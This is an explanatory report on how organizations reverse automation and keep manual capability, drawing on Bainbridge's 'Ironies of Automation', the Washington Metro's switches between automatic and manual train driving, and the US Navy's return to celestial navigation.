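# How organizations reverse automation and what makes it possible

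## What it means to reverse automation

Automation moves a task from people to a machine or a computer program. Reversing it means returning the task to people, in part or in whole, for a few hours or for good. Engineers and managers also call this rollback or de-automation. Organizations do it for different reasons. The Washington Metro went back to manual driving after a fatal collision in 2009, and Ukrainian grid crews closed circuit breakers by hand after hackers had opened them in 2015. Other organizations found that the machine did the work badly. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists this last case as "quality-driven reversion", one of seven pathways by which AI affects jobs.

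The shop checkout is a familiar example. A cashier used to ring up each item, take the money and give change. At self-service kiosks, customers scan the items and a machine charges them, while computers at banks and card processors settle card payments. Shops have since undone parts of these changes, though not always willingly.

### Capability, fallback and stop control

Manual capability means the people, equipment, information and authority needed to do a task without the automated system. For a shop, that means a cashier, a cash drawer, prices a person can read, and permission to sell without the system. A fallback is a prepared way to keep working when the system is off or cannot be trusted, such as a float of coins, a pad of paper receipts, and staff who know when to use them.

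A stop control only switches the automated system off. Every kiosk has a power switch, for example, but using it doesn't serve the people in the queue. An organization can therefore have an excellent stop control and no fallback for doing the work.

Reversal also differs from algorithm abandonment, which *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organization's decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its harms. Abandonment includes tools that were never used, and an organization that drops a tool may stop doing the task altogether. In a reversal, people have to take up the task again. One case in the paper fits both descriptions. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Many lost hours, and no official could explain why. One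 person who lost hours asked the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people.

### Chosen, ordered and forced reversals

In November 2023 Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, announced that it would remove the self-checkouts from most of its stores. The decision was voluntary, so Booths could set its own pace. The company's stated reason was that "colleagues serving customers delivers a better customer experience" (quoted in Mollman, 2023). According to Reuters' *UK Supermarket Booths To Scrap Most Self-Service Tills*, no British grocer of significant size had done this before, and Tesco and Sainsbury's had been opening thousands of kiosks.

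An organization that is ordered to reverse automation doesn't set its own deadline. In September 2025, Long Beach, California, passed an ordinance that requires one employee for every three self-checkout stations. *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026) gives its effective date as 22 September, so shops had at most three weeks to comply. Rhode Island gave its grocers just over six months. Its law, enacted in June 2026 and in force from January 2027, requires one staffed checkout for every three self-service ones, with exemptions at night and in emergencies.

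In Long Beach, it is hard to say whether stores were ordered to reverse automation or chose to. Donegan reports in *Monday Morning Coffee*, a Long Beach newsletter, in August 2026 that 10 of 13 affected stores in a city survey had closed their self-checkout lanes completely. The ordinance did not require them to close the lanes, but they did so after it made the kiosks more expensive and more awkward to run. The Arkansas reversal was more clearly ordered, since a state court invalidated the algorithm, though that took three years and officials resisted throughout.

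Automation can be reversed without anyone deciding to do it. On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time, the power failed across Spain and Portugal, and card terminals, phones and traffic lights went down. A forced reversal like this one happens without warning, so an organization can rely only on what it already has in place.

### Kept, restored or abandoned

During the 2025 power outage in Spain and Portugal, some shops still had what they needed to work by hand. Catalan News' *Businesses turn to cash only sales as they stay open* (2025) describes a bar near Sants station in Barcelona where staff took cash, wrote receipts on pieces of paper and washed up by hand. Many large supermarkets shut because they had no way to take payment, according to The Star's *Outage leaves Spaniards and Portuguese trapped, unable to pay and feeling powerless* (2025). They had not kept whatever ability they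 once had to take cash, at least in a building without electricity.

Habit gave the small shops some help. *How do we pay when the power goes out?* (González Constán, 2026), a post on the central bank's blog, reports that cash was still the most common way to pay in Spanish shops and that 57% of people used it every day in 2025. González Constán works in the bank's cash department and is not neutral on the merits of cash. Customers had coins on them and staff handled coins daily, so nobody had to relearn anything.

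Accountants at a Finnish IT services firm of almost 1,000 employees had to relearn how to account for fixed assets, meaning the equipment and other property whose value a company writes down year by year. A specialised program had done this for over a decade, but in 2015 management replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked the function. The accountants then had to work out the write-downs themselves, typically in a spreadsheet. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewed 16 people at the firm and at the program's vendor. The accountants had lost some of their expertise during the automated years, which had gone unnoticed while the program ran. They found the manual procedures cumbersome and thought mistakes likely. The evidence is thin, since only three people in the first thirteen interviews brought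 up the program and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues knew of no earlier research on what happens to skills when a firm withdraws automation.

### The four parts of manual capability

A shop can have three of the four parts and still be unable to sell. The missing part may be equipment. During the blackout, some Spanish cash machines shut down with banknotes still inside because they had no battery or no network connection, so people could not withdraw their money.

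The pharmacy near Sants station had staff, stock and a way to take cash, but it lacked information. The pharmacists could not open the electronic prescriptions, so they did not know for certain which medicines each patient was supposed to get. They filled in some of this from memory, since they knew their regular patients, and judged case by case whether a patient could wait. A supermarket has a similar problem if its prices exist only in the database behind the scanner.

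Reversing automation also requires authority, which is easy to overlook because it takes no money or space. The pharmacists could decide on the spot to hand over medicine without the usual record and let lifelong patients pay later. A cashier in a large chain may know how to sell a loaf of bread on trust but not have permission to do it. In Arkansas, some people wanted the algorithm gone, but the officials with the power to remove it did not want to.

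Reversing automation also requires enough competent people to do the work. Long Beach retailers reported longer queues after the kiosks closed, as one would expect if a store shuts its kiosks without opening as many staffed lanes. Staff numbers are visible on a rota, but competence is harder to see.

### Bainbridge's argument

The standard explanation of how competence disappears comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over if they fail. The paper reports no new experiment, and its strength is in the chain of reasoning it presents.

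Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which mostly means watching the machine and stepping in when it goes wrong.

Taking manual control of an automated process requires skill. Experienced operators bring the process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a beginner.

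The operator also has to understand the plant well enough to work out what failed. People build this understanding by acting on the plant and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that practice. They recall what they learned quickly only if they use it often. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

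Taking over manual control also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

When an operator takes over from the machine, something has usually gone wrong, so the job is harder than ordinary manual work was. It requires above-average skill, but the operator has become less skilled.

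Bainbridge thought operators could not monitor an automated system closely. Even motivated people can pay useful attention to a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster or better than a person can.

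The more reliable a machine is, the less practice people get at doing its work, and the less prepared they are to take over when it stops. A checkout attendant who has only ever minded kiosks, for example, has never cashed up a till. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. The training budget is presumably also the easiest to cut, since nothing has gone wrong for years.

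Strauch's 2017 tribute *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, applies the argument to later accidents. On one cruise ship, the captain and staff captain gave the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state, widened its steering limit to silence alarms, and left the bridge to the second mate. The ship's turns grew larger. The mate switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do, and the control for stopping the automatic system worked. But each manual correction made the swings larger, until the ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

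Strauch reads this as happening almost exactly as Bainbridge predicted, and the swings do look just like the beginner's overshoot. It is less clear that the mate's skill had faded, because nobody knows how well the mate steered by hand before. The mate certainly lacked information about the settings the others had entered. The two senior officers steadied the ship when they ran back to the bridge, so there were people aboard who could control it, but they were not at the controls when they were needed.

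The argument has limits, some of which Bainbridge identified. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can shut down automatically and nobody needs to take over. This works for a supermarket, which can close for an afternoon, but not for an aircraft in flight. Organizations can deliberately restore practice through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or through simulators, though no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Automation also doesn't always erode skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on business software that found no deskilling, and other work in which people lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system, which may be a fair trade as long as the system remains available.

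Recent writers have applied the argument to AI with few changes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues that if software checks the work, people lose the practice that made them good checkers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own, and warns that some users may never form the skills at all. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) calls this "never-skilling." Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation. Never-skilling matters for reversal because a person can refresh a faded skill faster than they can learn a new one.

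### When a reversal has succeeded

A reversal succeeds if people do the work at an acceptable volume and level of safety for as long as needed, and if the reversal removes the fault that prompted it. Acceptable levels depend on the situation and may be well below the machine's.

The bar near Sants station passes the test because it kept serving food during the power cut, although mostly cold sandwiches, and cash payments didn't need electricity. It might not have passed on the third day, since other shops soon ran out of bread, milk and water. The pharmacy probably passes on volume, but nobody recorded how safe its improvised decisions were.

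Banco de España (2025) found that card payments and cash withdrawals fell by about 55% on the day of the blackout, compared with a similar Monday three weeks earlier. That figure understates how far the automated system failed, because it includes a normal morning's trade before the power went out. Nobody counted how much business shops did in cash, which would be the more useful figure.

The result in Long Beach is harder to judge. The city wanted to reduce theft, but in Donegan's account neither retailers nor union representatives give a count of thefts. Retailers complain of queues and confusing rules, while union representatives say that their members' workload is lighter and the stores are safer. The work continued, but it is unclear whether theft fell.

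An automated system's faults can also persist after the system is removed. Amazon built an experimental tool between 2014 and 2017 that scored job applicants from one to five stars, and dropped it after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, points out that recruiters who had seen the scores for years might have gone on applying the same standards without the tool, but there is no independent account of how Amazon hired afterwards to show whether they did.

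### What the record leaves out

Evidence about reversals comes from accident investigations, court and government papers, interviews inside firms, company announcements, experiments on skill, and economic models. The case records among these are limited to cases that someone had a reason to write down.

Firms that try to reverse automation, fail, and switch the system back on have no reason to tell anyone. Others never try because everyone who knew the work has left, so they have no attempt to report, and they may not even know they have lost the ability. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of automated accounting, found that workers and managers can both fail to acknowledge skill loss. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that people who study business see too little failure, and draw false lessons about what works, because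 only surviving organizations are available for study.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with the organization giving the algorithm up. That 60% is not a reliable success rate for such campaigns, because the researchers picked cases partly for the amount of public documentation and suspected that organizations had reasons, such as shareholder pressure, that never appeared in public sources.

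Sources on reversing automation are biased in different directions. Accident reports make people look worse at taking over than they are, because investigators write about manual takeovers that end in injuries, not about the officer who switches to hand steering and has an uneventful watch. Company announcements make reversals look better. Booths, for example, explained its decision when it had high hopes for it.

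## The Washington Metro's returns to manual driving

When the Washington Metro opened in 1976, computers drove its trains while a person sat at the front to watch. In 1995, Metro's managers banned almost all manual driving. They have since returned the whole system to manual driving twice, for 20 months from 1999 and for about 15 years from 2009. The record is unusually detailed because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, examined a fatal collision that followed the ban and another that led to the second return to manual driving.

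Railway engineers rank automation in four grades, from GoA 1 to GoA 4. The table is based on the *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025) from the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro.

| Grade | Starting and stopping | Closing the doors | Handling disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
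| GoA 3 | Automatic | Attendant on the train | Attendant on the train |
| GoA 4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

Metro's engineers designed the railway for GoA 2. When Metro "goes manual," it drops to GoA 1, which is only a partial reversal. The driver works the throttle and brakes, but the train control system still sets a speed limit and stops a train that exceeds it. Drivers can turn off this protection, but Metro allows that only when equipment is broken and there is no other way to move the train.

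### The order of November 1995

For most of Metro's first 20 years, controllers let drivers take over on above-ground track in rain or snow. In 1988 management added a weekly period of compulsory manual driving so that drivers could "familiarize themselves with manual train operation". From 1991 drivers also made the first trip of each morning by hand, because night crews might have left tools on the track.

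Metro ended routine manual driving between 17 and 20 November 1995, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). Between 11 and 14 November, an unusual number of trains had developed flat spots on their wheels, which form when a wheel locks and slides. Most of the damage seemed to happen under manual driving, though nobody knew why. On 17 November, Metro's engineers began planning tests to find the cause, and the superintendent of the control centre told controllers to permit manual driving only in an emergency. A memo on 20 November cancelled the weekly practice and the manual first trips.

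The order didn't reduce the number of wheel flats. Metro recorded 82 in the six weeks before it and 92 in the six weeks after. Trains also ran past their stopping place at the platform more often. There were 14 of these overruns in the 17 days before the order, nine on the first day after it, and 85 in December. The NTSB accepted that other factors could have contributed, but it found no evidence that Metro's managers had noticed the increase.

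Metro had some reason to trust automatic operation. The general superintendent for rail called it "the safest operating mode we have", and the NTSB agreed that people had caused most of Metro's accidents. The only earlier fatal accident, in 1982, killed three passengers on a train under manual control.

### Shady Grove

On the snowy evening of 6 January 1996, trains on the Red Line were sliding past platforms. One of the line's two controllers later told investigators that he had asked several times for permission to let drivers switch to manual driving, and that the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent didn't remember the requests but said he would have refused them.

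Train T-111 overran one station by four cars and the next, Rockville, by one. Metro normally kept its trains below 59 mph with a setting that each train picked up at the platform. Because T-111's front car was beyond the platform at Rockville, the train lost the setting and defaulted to the highest speed the track allowed, 75 mph. The driver reported the problem shortly after leaving Rockville, and the controller told him to stay in automatic. About a minute later he radioed that the train had reached 75 mph. It ran through Shady Grove, the last station on the line, and hit a parked train about 470 feet beyond the platform. The driver died, and the two passengers were unhurt.

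The controller had worried about the speed, but he told investigators that he didn't feel he had an emergency in which he could "put my job on the line" and tell the driver to switch to manual. The NTSB concluded that controllers had responsibility for the trains but lacked the authority to carry it out. Neither the controller nor the driver knew that the brakes could not stop a train from that speed on icy rails in the distance available. Metro's engineers had data on the problem, but the managers who wrote the order never asked for it.

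The rule book gave the driver authority to stop a train he thought was in danger. But he had been driving trains for only two months, and the control centre had told him to carry on. He also didn't know that controllers were under orders to refuse manual driving, because the notice had gone only to control-centre staff.

T-111's driver never took over, so the collision is not evidence that drivers had lost their skill. The NTSB's finding on lost practice was a warning about later emergencies. It reasoned that equipment faults and track work would always require some manual driving, and that the order had left drivers no chance to learn it or keep it up. The NTSB did not test anyone's driving. The order had been in force for only seven weeks, a short gap for an experienced driver, but T-111's driver had started on 1 November and could have had at most three weeks of routine manual driving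 before it. A longer ban would have produced drivers who had hardly ever stopped a passenger train by hand.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) asked Metro to deal with both problems. Recommendation R-96-35 called for a way for drivers to "develop and maintain proficiency in manual train operation". R-96-32 called for procedures that let controllers step in at the first sign that the automatic system was failing, with clear rules on when to stop a train. Metro also changed its own rules after the crash, requiring controllers to stop any train that received a speed command above 49 mph in bad weather and have the driver take it to the next station by hand.

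### Relays and doors

Metro's first long return to manual driving ran from March 1999 to November 2000, after it discovered that relays along the tracks were failing. These electrically operated switches moved the points, set train speeds and controlled the signals. Hohmann (2009), in the Washington Post, counts four worrying incidents, including one in which the system ordered a train to travel at 45 mph where the limit was 15. Metro replaced thousands of relays and then returned to automatic driving.

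Manual driving made sense as a stopgap here, even though drivers depended on signals that ran through the same relays, because a driver who knows the line can ignore a command to go 45 mph on a stretch of track with a 15 mph limit.

In April 2008 Metro gave drivers back a smaller task, opening and closing the doors at every station, because doors had opened on the wrong side four times in 100 days. By August 2009 drivers had opened doors on the wrong side at least three times that year, a lower rate than under automatic control. But between March and May they also opened the doors at least 17 times on cars that had stopped short of the platform. Drivers can look out of the window to see where the platform is, a source of information that the door controls lack.

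### How a track circuit detects a train

Metro's track is divided into about 3,000 blocks, each with its own electrical circuit. A transmitter at one end of the block sends a signal into the rails, and a receiver at the other end picks it up. As long as the signal arrives, it holds a relay up, which indicates that the block is empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal away from the receiver. The relay drops, the block counts as occupied, and the control system slows or stops the train behind.

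Most faults in this arrangement are safe. If a wire breaks or the transmitter fails, the relay drops and an empty block looks occupied, which delays trains but doesn't endanger them.

According to NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect trains. The transmitter's amplifier produced stray pulses, which leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver. The receiver accepted them as the signal from the rails, so the relay stayed up, indicating an empty track, even when a train was there. The circuit had missed almost every train for five days, since a crew replaced one of its parts. Those trains had enough speed to roll into the next block, where the system detected them again.

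On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, train 214 entered the block slowly, at about 25 mph, because of congestion ahead. The system sends no speed command to a train it cannot detect, and Metro's trains stop when they receive none. Train 214 came to rest entirely inside the 738-foot block. Train 112, behind it, had also stopped, but the block ahead now appeared empty and its speed command rose from 0 to 55 mph. Train 112 accelerated around a curve and hit train 214 less than a minute later. The driver of train 112 had applied the emergency brake, but too late. Nine people died, including the driver.

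Only one of the two trains in the collision, train 112, was running automatically, although the Washington Examiner's *Metro board votes to automate Red Line fully with driverless trains* (2026) says both were. The driver of train 214 was driving manually, against the rules, because he didn't trust the computer to stop in the right place at stations. The NTSB found that the circuit failed to detect trains whether they were driven manually or automatically. His low speed mattered because a faster train might have rolled through the block, but congestion could have slowed an automatic train in the same way.

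### A manual mode that shared the fault

After the crash, Metro ordered drivers to run every train by hand. John Catoe, the general manager, said this would continue until Metro had corrected everything that had gone wrong on 22 June. Hohmann reported that the idea was that drivers would be more engaged and could use their judgement if something failed.

A manual driver's judgement on Metro, though, depended on information from the same track circuits. The cab display shows the highest safe speed, which the system calculates from which blocks ahead appear occupied. If train 112's driver had been driving by hand, the display would still have shown 55 mph, and the curve and a fence would still have hidden the stopped train. She might have chosen to go more slowly, but nothing in the cab would have given her a reason to.

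Piers Connor, a British train systems expert, told Hohmann in August 2009 that the design problem was "still present in the system". Tests later that year confirmed this. Between late October and the end of December, Metro's technicians checked 1,482 track circuits that drivers had been running trains over by hand for months. They found stray pulses like those at Fort Totten in 82 of the circuits, and in eight the pulses were strong enough to need correction.

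The control centre could not have caught the error either, because its screens used data from the same circuits. These were generating about 8,000 false-reading alarms a week, which Metro had classed as minor. If a train disappeared from every circuit for 30 seconds, the software deleted it from the screen without an alarm.

A better test of the circuits would have prevented the crash, and Metro already had one. Its engineers had written it after a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect trains in 2005 and caused two near-collisions. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew about the test. So the skill Metro had let decline was maintenance, and putting drivers back at the controls did nothing to restore it.

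The 2009 reversal therefore kept the trains running but did not remove the fault that prompted it. It may also have reassured riders, and drivers who handle the train all day are probably quicker to notice an odd speed command. But a manual mode protects against a fault only if the driver can learn of the danger without relying on the faulty part.

### Driving by hand for fifteen years

Metro could make the switch quickly because a GoA 2 train already has everything a GoA 1 train needs. Every train had a driver in a cab with a working throttle, brake handle and mode switch. Drivers were also in practice, because before the crash they generally drove by hand for the first hour of service each morning, wherever crews were working on the track, and above ground in bad weather. Metro did this mainly for immediate safety, but it also had the effect that R-96-35 asked for. A spokesman told Hohmann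 that Metro had never really had a period of fully automatic running, which was true except for the seven weeks before Shady Grove.

Trains were slower under manual control because drivers spent longer at platforms and accelerated more gently. Metro had no precise figures, but a spokeswoman guessed that this could add a couple of minutes to a trip from one end of a line to the other. The gaps between trains grew longer and less even, and rides became jerkier as drivers braked for the train ahead. The work was also more tiring. Drivers could spend up to 5 hours and 45 minutes at the controls before a 20-minute break, and their union pressed Metro to make sure they got it. Elisa Nichols, a safety consultant, warned that the repetitive work could make drivers complacent.

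The return to automatic running in 2024 and 2025 provides a later estimate of the lost time. METRO Magazine reported that end-to-end trips became eight minutes shorter on the Red Line, about three on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, and one or two on the Yellow and Green. These figures overstate the delay from manual driving, because Metro raised its speed limits at the same time, from 59 mph to as much as 75 in places.

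WMATA's plan describes the railway as manual from 2009 to 2025, which leaves out an earlier attempt to return to automatic operation. Mass Transit's *Metro to Return Red Line to ATO Operation* (2015) carried an announcement that, after years of signal upgrades, eight-car Red Line trains would return to automatic on 13 April 2015, while six-car trains stayed in manual. By 2023 Metro's rules again required manual driving. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent body that oversees safety on Metro, describes in *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) a driver who broke those rules in March 2023 by running a Silver Line train in automatic, and who overran a station by one and a half cars.

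### The return to automatic and the dispute over overruns

Metro put the Red Line back into automatic operation on 15 December 2024. Drivers also needed training for this change, to learn how to supervise the computer, when to take over from it and what to do when it malfunctioned. According to WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update*, the course included classroom scenarios and four hours in a simulator.

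Metro kept manual driving for certain conditions, including slippery rails, severe weather, crews on the track, and stretches where trains in both directions share one track. Drivers still get some practice, but mostly when driving is hardest. After a month of dry weather, a driver's next manual stop may be on wet leaves. The weekly sessions that began in 1988 let drivers practice under ordinary conditions, and they are the clearest case in Metro's history of manual driving purely for practice. Metro's lists of conditions for manual driving under the new system don't include any similar sessions.

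The problem with automatic operation was station overruns. WMSC (2025) counted 217 on the Red Line in automatic operation between 15 December and early April, compared with 21 in manual operation. The commission told Metro that automatic operation was "driving the risk associated with station overruns in the wrong direction" and refused to approve extending it to other lines.

The comparison of 217 with 21 is weaker than it looks, because most trains were in automatic. If drivers made fewer than about 9% of the stops, they overran more often per stop than the computer did, though they were also driving in worse conditions. The comparison with earlier years is stronger. *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (Lukert, 2025) reports about 220 overruns on the Red Line since December, against 144 on all six lines in all of 2023, when people drove the trains. That is nearly two a day on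 one line, compared with one every two or three days across the entire railway.

WMATA's *ATO Riders Advisory Council update* (2025) reported that trains had stopped at the right marker in 99.98% of 1,158,288 automatic stops by 3 June, and that overruns had fallen by 70% since the first weeks. The remaining 0.02% comes to about 230 misses, which is close to the commission's count, but Metro's managers and the commission disagreed about how much a miss matters.

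Metro had disagreed with safety officials before about the seriousness of overruns. In 1996 its managers told the NTSB that they regarded overruns as an inconvenience to passengers, when the railway had 400 to 450 a year. The NTSB pointed out that a one-car overrun had set off the events at Shady Grove, and in recommendation R-96-36 it asked Metro to find the cause. In June 2025 WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver* (2025) announced that there had been "no safety issues" in automatic operation since December, although the safety commission had classed the overruns as a safety hazard two months earlier. Metro had been wrong to dismiss overruns before, though most only inconvenience passengers, and the system that separates trains is separate from the one that stops them at platforms.

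Between February and May, Metro clarified when a driver should stop a train, sent staff to ride with drivers, and turned off a function on its older cars that could cancel a station stop. The WMSC approved automatic operation on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May, after Metro showed that these measures were in place (WMSC, 2025). WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025) reported that automatic trains started there on 23 May and had 25 overruns in the first ten days, compared with 40 at the same stage on the Red Line. The remaining lines followed on 15 June.

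Nobody had yet fully explained the overruns. Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* reported in June that a software change might deal with some of them, but that questions about electrical interference remained. Metro expected to need three to six months of work and testing before making changes across the system. The commission had accepted that Metro could reduce the overruns and run the trains safely in the meantime, which seems reasonable given that there was a driver in every cab.

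### A Red Line without drivers

On 23 April 2026 Metro's board endorsed a plan to modernise the Red Line, with $913 million in its budget for the next six years. The resolution, in WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026), adopts a general vision, funds the development stage and authorises Metro to apply for federal money. Staff must return to the board for approval of a preferred design. The Washington Examiner reported the decision as a vote for driverless trains by 2032, which goes further than the resolution does.

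The plan would replace the track circuits with communications-based train control, a signaling system in which equipment on the trains exchanges data with central computers. It would also add platform doors to keep people off the tracks and run trains at GoA 4, which requires no staff on board.

Amalgamated Transit Union Local 689, which represents about 8,500 WMATA employees, objects mainly to the last part. Its spokesman, Benjamin Lynn, said the step was premature and that Metro should first deal with about $15 billion of repairs it had already identified (Ryan 2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*). The union worries about jobs and the safety of passengers on a train with no operator. Workers also complained of frequent glitches that drivers have to fix, according to the Washington Examiner.

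Management argues that the repairs and the new system overlap. The Red Line's equipment is 43 years old on average, replacement parts are hard to find, and Metro has to replace its signals whether or not it keeps drivers. WMATA also expects platform doors to cut deaths and trespassing on the tracks by 80% to 100%. Randy Clarke, the general manager, said modernisation would make the railway "even safer and more efficient".

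These are good arguments for new signals and platform doors, but neither requires Metro to remove the drivers. WMATA's plan attributes 72% of the benefits to the signals and describes the doors as worthwhile by themselves. The case for full automation (GoA 4) rests more on cost. WMATA estimates that new signals would lower the cost of running additional trains by 4%, and that full automation would lower it by 41%, largely because Metro could add trains without adding staff. That saving depends largely on running trains without drivers, who made it possible for Metro to return to manual driving in 2009.

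How much manual capability Metro would keep depends on choices it has not yet made. The equipment is the easiest part to keep. The Red Line would use converted versions of cars that have cabs today, and Barcelona has trains that can run with or without a driver.

Giving drivers information that doesn't depend on the automatic system is harder. Replacing the track circuits would remove the kind of fault that caused the Fort Totten crash. But a driver who took over would presumably learn the position of the train ahead from the new central computers, so manual driving would again share the automatic system's faults. Metro could avoid this by keeping a second, independent way to detect trains, though it would then have to maintain some of the trackside equipment it wants to remove.

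Qualified drivers are the hardest part of manual operation to keep. Metro would still need them while it builds the system, because it plans to convert the line in segments, with trains changing modes at the stations between them. Once the last segment is finished, nobody would need to drive a passenger train on an ordinary day. Metro could keep a reserve of qualified staff and give them regular manual runs, as it did from 1988, but a reserve large enough to run a full timetable would use up much of the savings from automation. A smaller reserve could bring stranded trains to a station and perhaps run a limited service.

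WMATA's plan leaves the final grade of automation open, and its cost estimates still cover options from new signals with drivers to unattended trains (GoA 4). With new signals at GoA 2, Metro could still return to manual driving as it did in 2009, because every train would have a driver on board. At GoA 4, it would need to decide in advance how many drivers to keep and how often they should drive.

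## The US Navy's return to sextants and physical throttles

Metro could go back to manual driving in 2009 because its drivers had stayed in practice. The US Navy let the skill of finding a ship's position from the stars lapse almost completely after 2006, and has been trying to restore it since 2011. In 2019 it decided to put throttle levers back on destroyers whose crews had been controlling the engines by touch screen. The Navy chose both changes and set its own timetable, although the second followed a collision that killed ten sailors.

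### Finding a position from the stars

At any moment each star is directly above one point on Earth, and an almanac lists where that point is. A navigator measures the star's height above the horizon with a sextant, a handheld instrument with mirrors and a sliding arm. The higher the star, the nearer the ship is to the point beneath it, so one measurement puts the ship somewhere on a large circle around that point. A second star gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points. The ship's position, or "fix", is the crossing near where the navigator already thought the ship was.

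A sextant reading that is off by only a sixtieth of a degree moves the circle of position by a nautical mile, and near the equator a clock that is off by four seconds can do the same. Lt. Alex Reardon, who taught the subject at the Naval Academy, says in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* that GPS finds a ship to within yards, while even a skilled celestial navigator may be off by several miles. Reardon's colleague Ryan Rogers gave a smaller error, 1.5 miles, in the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*. Either is accurate enough in mid-ocean but far too coarse for a narrow channel, where crews can use radar and landmarks instead.

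Unlike Metro's manual mode, a sextant shares no parts with the system it backs up. It works when an enemy jams GPS and when the ship has no electricity. But it needs a clear sky, and it replaces only one of GPS's functions. Brian Weeden, a former Air Force officer, points out in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* that the US military also uses GPS to synchronise all its operations.

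### What the Navy dropped and when

The Navy trains its navigators by several routes, and it dropped and restored the subject at different times on each.

| Who | Training ended | Training resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Academy students | 1998 (full course), 2006 (the rest) | 2015 |
| Officer trainees at civilian universities (NROTC) | 2000 | Trial courses at three units, 2015–16 |
| Ships' navigators and their assistants | 2006 | 2011 |
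| Junior ship's officers and enlisted navigation specialists (quartermasters) | 2006 | 2017 |

According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), Officer Candidate School, one route into the officer corps, did not teach celestial navigation at all in the years before 2015.

Sources disagree about when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Los Angeles Times gives 1998, while Arneson, writing for the Academy's press office, gives 2006. Both are probably right. In 1998 the superintendent cut a required second-year course that a curriculum review had called outdated, and added lessons on computer navigation. Some teaching seems to have continued in other courses until 2006, when the Navy removed the subject from the core skills it expected of its sailors. An Academy official told Ocean Navigator, a magazine for offshore sailors, that the Academy had given up the sextant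 because Navy requirements had changed, which fits the later date.

The Navy's head of training, Rear Admiral Michael White, said the Navy had stopped teaching celestial navigation because young officers needed the time to learn the Voyage Management System, an electronic chart that combines data from GPS, radar and other sensors. That system later became easier to use and required less training, which presumably left time to teach celestial navigation again.

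The Navy gave more than one reason for bringing back sextants. Rogers said the trouble with relying on computers was that "there's no backup". Reardon cited cyberattacks, but a Navy spokeswoman, Kate Meadows, denied that fear of them had influenced the Academy's decision. Arneson calls cyberattacks a less likely cause of failure than ordinary breakdowns. Reardon had been through such a breakdown, when flooding in a ship's generators cut all its power, and found it "a little bit scary" not to be comfortable with celestial navigation.

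White's other reason was that officers should understand what the electronics are doing. The minesweeper USS Guardian, for example, ran onto a reef near the Philippines in 2013. Its digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place, and its crew relied entirely on GPS and did not heed the lighthouses. A star sight would not have saved the ship, because the error was in the chart. But officers used to checking one source against another might have heeded the lighthouses.

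### Three hours of theory

The Academy's 2015 lessons took up three hours of a longer navigation course for third-year students and consisted of slides, homework and tests. The Academy called this "celestial familiarization", and its spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that students "do not learn to use the sextant". Peter Hogan, a student who held one in class, thought learning to use it in the field could take a whole year of classes.

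The three-hour course therefore made students familiar with celestial navigation but did not teach them to do it. It may still serve White's second purpose, since an officer who knows the principle has some basis for doubting a screen, though nobody seems to have tested whether graduates of the course do doubt their screens. It does little for the first purpose. Officers at the Navy's surface warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island, received 26 hours of teaching that included sextant practice and the full set of calculations, which is closer to what a person needs to find a ship's position.

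Judging the Navy only by the Academy would be unfair, because each ship needs only a few people who can navigate by sextant and have done so recently.

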